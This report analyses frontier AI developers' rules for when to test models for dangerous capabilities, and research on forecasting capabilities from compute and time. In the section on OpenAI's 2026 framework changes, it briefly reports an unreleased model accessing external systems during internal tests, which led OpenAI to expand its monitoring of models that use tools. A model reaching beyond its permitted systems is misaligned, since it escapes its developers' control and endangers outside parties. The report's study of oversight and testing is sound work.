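The main argument for a small multiple is that it limits overshoot. Suppose a score of 9% on a test sets off a warning and 50% marks the critical level. A model scores just under 9%, and the log-odds of its score rise by three units for every tenfold increase in effective compute. If the next test comes after a twofold increase, the model will score about 20%. After a sixfold increase, it will already score 50%.

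A shorter testing interval also allows a smaller buffer. Testing at every twofold increase with a threefold buffer gives the same margin of 1.5 as Anthropic's fourfold interval and sixfold buffer. Testers would predict the score of a model with a third of the critical effective compute instead of a sixth, and the shorter extrapolation should be more reliable.

But a small multiple means many more tests. The table applies each multiple to the earlier example of a 100-day training run that ends at 100 times the effective compute of the last model tested. The last column shows the fall in the model's loss over one interval, using a scaling exponent of 0.05.

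| Testing interval | Days on which tests fall due | Fall in loss between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 3% |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 4, 16, 64 | 7% |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 6, 36 | 9% |

Under OpenAI's rule, three rounds of tests would fall due in the first eight days. Each round took a good deal of work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes fine-tuning the model for dangerous abilities and then testing it with and without safeguards. If OpenAI made one fine-tuned version for each of its four kinds of risk, six rounds would require 24 versions, while testing at sixfold intervals would require only eight. Anthropic lengthened its own three-month timetable to leave more time for thorough tests.

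Small increases in effective compute are also harder to measure. If a developer estimates effective compute from loss, a 1% error in the loss is nearly a third of the change expected from a twofold increase, but about an eighth of that from a sixfold increase. Errors like this would cause the developer to run some tests too early and others too late.

The choice therefore depends a lot on the kind of test. A developer can easily run quick automated tests at every doubling, and being somewhat wrong about when a doubling has occurred does little harm. Thorough tests, with fine-tuning and outside experts, need a longer interval and a buffer large enough to cover it. OpenAI combined a short interval with demanding tests, which would have been hard to keep up during a large training run. Google DeepMind's interval was more realistic, but it needed a buffer of about eightfold or more.

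### METR's comparison of the policies

In November 2024, METR counted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the three frontier AI developers with detailed public policies of this kind. All three policies included a multiple of effective compute at the time. METR also mentioned Magic, which had committed to testing its frontier coding models for dangerous abilities before deploying them.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The commitments required them to assess models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A company could do this without calculating effective compute.

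METR's 2024 comparison covered only the first three policies, so it doesn't show whether later ones included a multiple. METR summarized what the three had in common as testing before deployment, during training and after deployment. It repeated this description in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and by then Google DeepMind had abandoned its multiple.

### What Google DeepMind tests now

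Google published version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February 2025. It now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might represent an exceptional increase in capabilities. It kept the early warning tests and added an "alert threshold", a result that would show that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If faster progress made the safety buffer inadequate, Google could test more often or change the alert threshold.

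An alert threshold still requires an estimate of how much a model might improve between tests. The first version set the interval between tests at a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. Google has since replaced both numbers with "regularly", so outsiders can no longer work out how large the buffer needs to be. It had planned to put the first version into full effect by early 2025, about when it replaced the sixfold rule.

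Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Under version 3.1, Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it has improved materially in a way that could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

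Google examines a later version after a round of post-training to see whether it has improved that much. It considers the model's origin, size and results on general benchmarks, among other things, and may run lighter, automated versions of the early warning tests. Google's 2024 definition of effective compute also included size and performance, but Google no longer combines them into a single number with a fixed trigger. It also pays more attention to post-training, which it measured only in months under the first version of the procedure.

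Google also describes the alert thresholds as "marginally" earlier than the critical levels. If a model reaches an alert threshold but turns out to be far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold. This makes sense if the alarm was false, but without a stated minimum buffer, outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold leaves enough warning.

### What OpenAI tests now

OpenAI removed the twofold rule in version 2 of its framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tests for any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, if OpenAI has not already documented safeguards for the risks involved. That includes:

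- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if OpenAI only uses it internally
- an existing model, if changes in how people can use it make the earlier assessment out of date
- a minor update or a smaller model derived from a larger one, if its capabilities have increased unexpectedly

OpenAI tests a model during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. It then chooses a suitable point in training for the test. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, decides unclear cases.

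This covers some important cases that a compute multiple would miss, such as a new product that gives an old model access to more tools. But for models still in training, OpenAI is obliged to test for danger only if it first predicts that the model may be dangerous. The twofold rule avoided this problem by requiring a test at every doubling, whether or not anyone expected a bad result.

OpenAI also divided its tests into two kinds. Every model covered by the framework goes through automated tests, with scores set in advance to indicate that it may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", which may involve experts or laboratory studies. This division eases much of the conflict between small and large multiples, because the automated tests can keep up with frequent releases while the deep dives get the time they need.

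### Why the two companies dropped their multiples

Google explained several changes in version 2.0, including why it removed autonomy as a separate area of risk, but its passage on testing gives no reason for dropping the numbers. OpenAI's list of twelve changes in version 2 does not mention the twofold rule.

OpenAI did explain why it needed more automated testing. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its announcement, it wrote that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". If so, a rule that counts doublings during training runs would miss some of the improvement. This may well be why OpenAI gave up the multiple, but the company did not say so.

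AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 of the framework clearer than the beta about how tests and safeguards fit together, but underspecified and inadequate, especially on the risk that a model might act against its developers' intentions. It also complained that OpenAI generally hadn't stated how confident it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

Another plausible reason is that effective compute is hard to measure. Anthropic had called measuring it an unsolved research problem. OpenAI and Google DeepMind presumably faced the same problem, but neither gave it as a reason.

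### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit with new laws in California and the European Union, and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Less than three months later, it announced a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI cited two developments. The first was an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests in that incident. The second was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek reported that OpenAI was rewriting its entire safety rulebook. OpenAI wrote more cautiously that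 it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

Both developments concerned models that OpenAI had not yet released, and tests timed around a release come late for risks of this kind. OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of what models do, but it did not bring back the twofold rule, which would have required tests during training. For any model at least as capable as Sol, one of OpenAI's earlier models, the monitoring now covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) in which the model uses tools. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

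Continuous monitoring doesn't require a testing interval, but OpenAI still has to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol. This judgment, like Anthropic's rule of pausing at 1× effective compute, compares two existing models and doesn't require a scaling curve.

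## How well compute has predicted test scores

The rules requiring tests at every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in effective compute rested on the assumption that a given increase improves ability by a roughly predictable amount. Researchers have tested this assumption several times since 2023, mostly with physical compute. Compute has predicted loss very well and average scores across many tasks fairly well, but it has often failed to predict scores on individual tasks. This makes it less useful for safety policies, because capability thresholds concern particular abilities, such as hacking.

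### Why a test score is harder to predict than loss

A model's loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, and it depends on how much probability the model gives each correct token. If a model raises the probability of the correct next word from 20% to 30%, its loss falls, even if it still gives a different word a higher probability. But a test may have only a few hundred questions, each marked right or wrong, so small improvements may not change the score until many have accumulated.

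Long answers make this worse. Suppose all 20 tokens of an answer have to be right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will produce a correct answer about 1% of the time. That rises to 12% at 90% per token, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Someone who saw only the scores would see almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise. Researchers can smooth out some of these jumps by grading answers differently, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that a careful choice of measure doesn't remove all the irregularity.

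Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option 30% and the three wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 35% but one of the wrong ones 40%, so it gets the question wrong despite giving the right option a higher probability than the smaller model did. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

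One way around these problems is to predict loss from compute and then the score from the loss, but the second step is unreliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a more encouraging result, that loss corresponds to ability across model sizes and designs as long as the pre-training data stays the same. But developers rarely keep the same data from one generation to the next. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that post-training can shift scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute.

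Predicting when a score will cross a threshold is harder still, because an error in the score becomes an error in the date. In the earlier idealized case, log-odds rise by one unit with each tenfold increase in effective compute, which grows tenfold a year. If a model scores 42% when the forecaster expected 50%, models will reach a 50% threshold about four months late. If it scores 82% instead of 90%, they will reach a 90% threshold about eight months late, although the forecaster was wrong by the same eight points. If the threshold is success on a single pass-or-fail task, every model before the first success scores zero, so there is no trend to extend.

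### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind while it was training GPT-4. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, it trained smaller models by the same method, using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

L = aC^b + c

to their losses. Here b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any results from it, and the final loss came out very close to the curve. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, partly because loss is less noisy than other measures.

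OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions, using smaller models with up to 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It measured performance by the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, rather than by the number of problems solved. Going from 1% to 10% on a problem therefore counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible long before a model can solve the problem reliably. The average across problems followed an approximate power law in compute.

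OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. It published the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This accuracy is impressive over such a large range of compute, but the conditions were favourable. OpenAI used the same training method throughout, so it didn't have to estimate any gain in algorithmic efficiency. It also had to leave out problems that the smaller models never solved, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. Many dangerous abilities are probably like those problems, in that small models show no sign of them.

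OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had tended to score worse than smaller ones. Extrapolating from those results would have predicted a further drop for GPT-4, but its score went up.

### Averages, single tasks and a shared measure of ability

OpenAI could hold its training method constant, but outsiders have to compare models that different companies trained in different ways. David Owen made this kind of comparison in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using a large collection of tasks called BIG-Bench. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), he found that compute could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks.

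Owen first adjusted each model's compute figure to the smallest amount that could have produced the same loss with the best balance of model size and data. He did this because developers often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on more text than is ideal for their size. The adjustment corrects for a poor balance, but not for better training methods.

An average score across many tasks is easier to predict than the score on one task, partly because errors cancel out. If forecasts for 100 tasks are each wrong by 20 points, in unrelated directions, the forecast for the average will typically be wrong by about two points, but a developer worried about one skill still faces an error of 20 points.

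Ruan and colleagues had more success with single tasks by adding a step between compute and the score. In simplified form, with S for a model's general ability, their method uses two equations:

S = θ log C + ν

log-odds of the score = βS + α

θ and ν reflect a model family's efficiency, while β and α depend only on the task. Suppose one family needs 10²³ FLOP to reach a certain level of ability and another needs 10²². If a researcher plots their scores on a task against compute, the result is two separate S-shaped curves. Plotted against ability, the points fall on one curve, so models from both families can help to fit it.

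In these equations, if two families have the same θ, the difference in ν is equivalent to multiplying physical compute by a constant, the A in the basic formula for effective compute. If θ differs, the multiple changes with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared transformers with LSTMs.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models that used no more training compute than Llama-2 7B, and tested them on 30 larger ones. They included tasks that other researchers had called "emergent" because models seemed to master them suddenly, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves to even smaller models, since otherwise the prediction would have been too easy. The ability measure predicted the larger models' scores much more accurately than training compute did. They preregistered their curves in May 2024,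 and by September they had tested them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the predictions remained accurate.

However, predicting one test score from others only shows that abilities tend to rise together. To predict when a model will reach a threshold, a forecaster also has to predict how fast general ability will grow.

### Compute against release date

Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict that growth for frontier models, and compared compute with a much simpler input, the model's release date. They tested six methods, three for each input. One method forecast scores directly from the input. The other two first predicted a measure of general ability, then forecast scores from that measure. The two measures were PC-1, which is Ruan and colleagues' main ability factor, and a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose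 the better one.

The test covered 38 models and six benchmarks. The models were sorted by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the earliest group and used to predict the next group's scores, then refitted with that group included to predict the one after. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate step | From training compute | From release date |
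|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the best forecasts, although compute was slightly better when there was no intermediate step. This is probably because a frontier model's release date reflects both growing compute and improving methods, while physical compute reflects only the first. If so, the result supports adjusting compute for efficiency, but Pimpale and colleagues didn't test effective compute.

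Release date is a much worse guide to models in general, since companies release small models alongside their best ones. Across all 38 models, Pimpale and colleagues found an error of 14.6 points when predicting scores from release date and 10.2 when predicting them from compute. They also warned that they had few frontier models to test on and that some forecasts reached only about two months ahead. A good fit to past data didn't guarantee a good forecast. Elo ratings rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, yet forecasts that combined the two had the largest errors in the table.

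To forecast scores for 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then scores from Elo ratings. PC-1 had done better in the test, but Elo ratings were available for almost every frontier model, and developers no longer published training compute for most of them. The forecasts covered three benchmarks for AI agents: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) and RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning). They ran 17 models on the first two with a simple set of tools and compared the results with the best public scores on leaderboards.

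Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with simple tools and 62% with the best public setup, although its training compute was the same. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for the two setups.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple tools | January 2026, best setup | Best setup reaches 90% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
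| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

On RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of a human expert, the forecasters predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026. They expected models to reach 1 around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They warned that all these forecasts might be too cautious because they didn't account for reasoning models, which use much more computation when they answer.

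The SWE-bench forecast seemed about right for at least the first six months. In an August 2025 comment on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Aaron Staley put the best score at about 75%, up from about 64% in April. If log-odds had risen steadily from 64% in April to the forecast 87% in January, the August score would have been 76%. Staley cited the scores to argue that models had fallen behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that had projected 85% by the end of August.

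In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which it had introduced in 2024, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score 84%, which is below the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues forecast. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up. A January score of either 87% or 80% would therefore have been weak evidence of whether the forecast was right about coding ability.

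### METR's time horizon

If release date predicts frontier scores as well as compute does, a forecaster might extend a trend over time instead of using compute. METR's time horizon is the best-known trend of this kind. METR pays experts to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the experts' time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which the model's fitted chance of success is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can work.

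A time horizon has no upper limit, unlike a percentage score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, which would have to double about four and a half times to reach a 40-hour working week. That would happen in late 2027 on the seven-month trend and in May 2026 on the 89-day trend.

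*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press article, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of the tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. By that account, the older trend predicted the week-long milestone more than a year too late and the newer trend predicted it about four months too early, though METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

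METR needed those changes because its tasks had become too easy for the latest models. It can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails often enough to show where its success rate drops to 50%. METR wrote in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At that point, nobody could use the measure to tell whether the trend was continuing, speeding up or slowing down.

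In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

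Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this weakness makes the time horizon misleading for real work. He cites internal OpenAI data, in which the length of task that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. His objection matters a great deal for forecasts about automating research, which involves plenty of judgment, but less for forecasts about hacking, where an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

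### The UK's estimates for cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses METR's approach to track hacking ability, measuring the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

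Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes on this measure, about five doublings short of eight hours. At the November rate, models would reach eight hours around the start of 2029, and at the February rate around September 2027. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 had done so on five of them. Six tasks are too few to estimate a horizon precisely, and AISI had timed few human experts on them, but both estimates look much too slow.

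AISI had checked that the 4.7-month estimate didn't depend on any single model: leaving one out gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this kind of check tests how well a trend fits past models. It can't rule out a later change, and the next two models were well above the trend.

AISI's method probably understated what the models could do, because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. AISI's tasks differ from Cybench's, but the results suggest that Pimpale and colleagues were also too cautious in expecting that models wouldn't score 90% on Cybench until December 2026.

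A separate study by the research firm Lyptus found a similar acceleration. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus estimated that these capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Forecasters could therefore get quite different dates from the same study, depending on which starting year they used.

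AISI responded by building harder tests. One, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a company with valuable research, and took five months to design, build and secure. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed it, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the models could break into a well-protected company. But Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that, according to the UK's AI minister, the test had been expected to last until the following year.

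### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

A trend over time doesn't show why progress sped up, and the cause affects whether a forecast based on compute would have been more accurate than one based on that trend. METR investigated the cause of a speedup at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by a score that combines many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

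If METR is right, forecasters who relied on physical compute or extended the trend from before October 2025 would have missed the acceleration. Forecasters who used effective compute could have predicted it, but only if they noticed that algorithmic efficiency was improving faster and raised their estimate in time.

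## Estimating algorithmic progress from language-model training loss

A forecaster needs to know how fast algorithmic efficiency improved in the past to notice when it starts improving faster. In March 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated from a statistical analysis of published language models that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Much of the later work on language models starts from this figure. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the same progress with experiments, and concluded that most of it came from two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. If so, a single yearly rate can mislead, because the efficiency gain depends on how much compute is used.

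### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. Each result was for one of three standard test texts, two from Wikipedia and one from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. The analysis required a model's loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data, and they had all four for 231 of the models. The largest of these models used more than 100 million times as much compute as the smallest.

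They fitted one scaling law to all the models together. Its basic form is

L = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that would remain however large both became. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. To include the fixed yearly gains for parameters and tokens described earlier, Ho and colleagues replaced N with N × e^(gt) and D with D × e^(ht), where t is the number of years since a reference date. Efficiency then grows by a factor of e^(g+h) a year.

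The formula also assumes that everyone who publishes at the same time has equally good methods. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the formula by fitting each to all the models but one and predicting the loss of the one left out. In their preferred variant, the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

If required compute halves every m months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/m) a year. Differences between the estimates compound, so they become very large over longer periods.

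| Halving time | Gain in one year | Gain in nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.2 million-fold |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 12,000-fold |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 210-fold |

Anthropic uses the 2.8-fold figure in its threshold for automated AI research.

When the study appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings, Ho and colleagues kept the central estimate of about eight months but widened the range to 2 to 22 months, or 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Anson Ho, one of the two lead authors, later explained in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) that they had calculated the wider interval with updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range close to the preprint's, citing a 2024 study for an improvement of two to six times a year.

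Ho and colleagues also extended their trend over the period from 2014 to 2023 and got an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. They called this a naive extrapolation because their data showed no gain of even 10,000-fold. To observe a gain that large, they would have needed an early model trained with a very large amount of compute, which researchers at the time probably never trained.

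The estimate covers pre-training only, so it leaves out gains from fine-tuning or better prompting. It also counts better training data as a better method, because the formula doesn't separate the effect of cleaner text from that of a design that learns more from the same text. The estimate is also little help in detecting recent changes in the rate. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change at the start of a chosen year, they found a pronounced speedup for 2017 and only slight ones for most other years, but they had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

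### Why compute and date are hard to separate

Models became larger and methods improved at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to lower loss. Suppose that every year the best models use four times as much compute and their loss falls by 10%. A forecaster who thinks loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is effective compute, calculates that a 10% fall takes 8.2 times as much effective compute. Physical compute grew by a factor of 4, so better methods must have contributed the remaining factor of 2.1.

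With an exponent of 0.04, the same fall takes 14 times as much effective compute, and methods account for a factor of 3.5 of that. With an exponent of 0.07, it takes 4.5 times as much, and methods account for a factor of only 1.1. All three accounts fit the data perfectly. Distinguishing them requires data from models that break the pattern, such as a late small model or an early large one.

The real data contain some of those, since researchers publish models of many sizes every year. But Ho and colleagues still listed the problem among their limitations, and it affected their results. They couldn't establish whether parameters or data had become more valuable, because neither gain was statistically significant by itself. When the fit attributed more of the gain to one, it attributed less to the other, and only the combined gain was reasonably stable.

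A more direct method, which needs no exponent, is to pick a loss that an older model achieved and look at how much compute later models needed to match it. Ho and colleagues did this for three older models and estimated that the compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's loss, every 5.9 months for GPT-2's and every 6.9 months for Gopher's. These estimates are based on few models and depend heavily on the target loss. The choice of target matters even more in image recognition, where *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a target accuracy of 60% and less than one month for 88%.

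Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out another source of error: some developers have better methods than others in the same year, and they choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the analysis attributes to data some of the improvement that came from methods, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because their methods let them succeed with less, the analysis overestimates it.

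Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much he assumed methods differ between developers, but errors this large look possible in either direction.

He also has reason to suspect that the original estimate is too high. In experiments that keep the method fixed, the exponent for data (q in the formula above) is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so if 0.37 is right, the estimated rate could be about nine times too high. Required compute would then halve every six years instead of every eight months.

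Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and it shouldn't be relied on heavily because it changes one number in the fit and keeps the rest. A new exponent would also change how much of the improvement the fit attributes to compute and how much to methods. Ho and colleagues had noticed the low exponent themselves and suggested that most of their models lay in a range of compute where curves with quite different exponents have similar slopes. Still, in his 2026 post, Ho called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill suggested relying more on experiments, in which the researcher decides which method each model gets.

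### What small experiments can account for

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Older or simpler alternative | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's input | Rescaling its output | 1.87-fold |
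| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | less than 1.05-fold |

Together with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, these changes improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other research for improvements they hadn't tested. They multiplied by 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, by 3 for better data, and by 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total came to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unaccounted for in Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate.

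One possible explanation was that some improvements help large models much more than a model of 3.6 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitting a scaling curve to each design. The transformer's loss above an estimated minimum of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^(−0.093), where C is training compute, and the LSTM's fell in proportion to C^(−0.067). A transformer with older versions of four components had an exponent of −0.089. The newer components therefore hardly changed the slope, but switching from LSTMs to transformers made it steeper, so the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that the switch increased compute efficiency by a factor of 352 at that scale.

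The other change that depended on scale was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. With 100 times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model about 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of 10 in this case, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. The older advice wastes more compute as models grow, because the split it recommends moves further from the best one. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that correcting it had made training 3.7 times as compute-efficient by 2023.

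The improvements that didn't depend on scale added a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Since the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divided up the credit by logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% by itself.

Ho and colleagues had found a much smaller benefit from the transformer, a factor of about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46. Their formula largely explains the difference. In it, transformers reduce the loss by a fixed percentage but have the same exponents as older designs. If the transformer's advantage really grew with compute, that growth could appear only in the yearly trend, where it would look like a steady flow of new ideas. They had also tried variants in which exponents differed or changed over time. Their preferred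 variant was only slightly more accurate than the alternatives, so the data on published models didn't establish which variant was right.

### What scale dependence means for a multiple

A simplified example shows why this matters for effective compute. Suppose an old method and a new one perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Above that, loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.06) with the old method and C^(−0.09) with the new one. The table ignores the minimum loss and sets the loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.

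| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Compute the old method would need to match the new one | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.76 | 0.66 | 10²¹ | 10 |
| 10²² | 0.58 | 0.44 | 10²⁴ | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.44 | 0.29 | 10²⁷ | 1,000 |

Someone who tested the new method at 10¹⁸ FLOP would conclude that it was useless. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it saves 99.9% of the compute.

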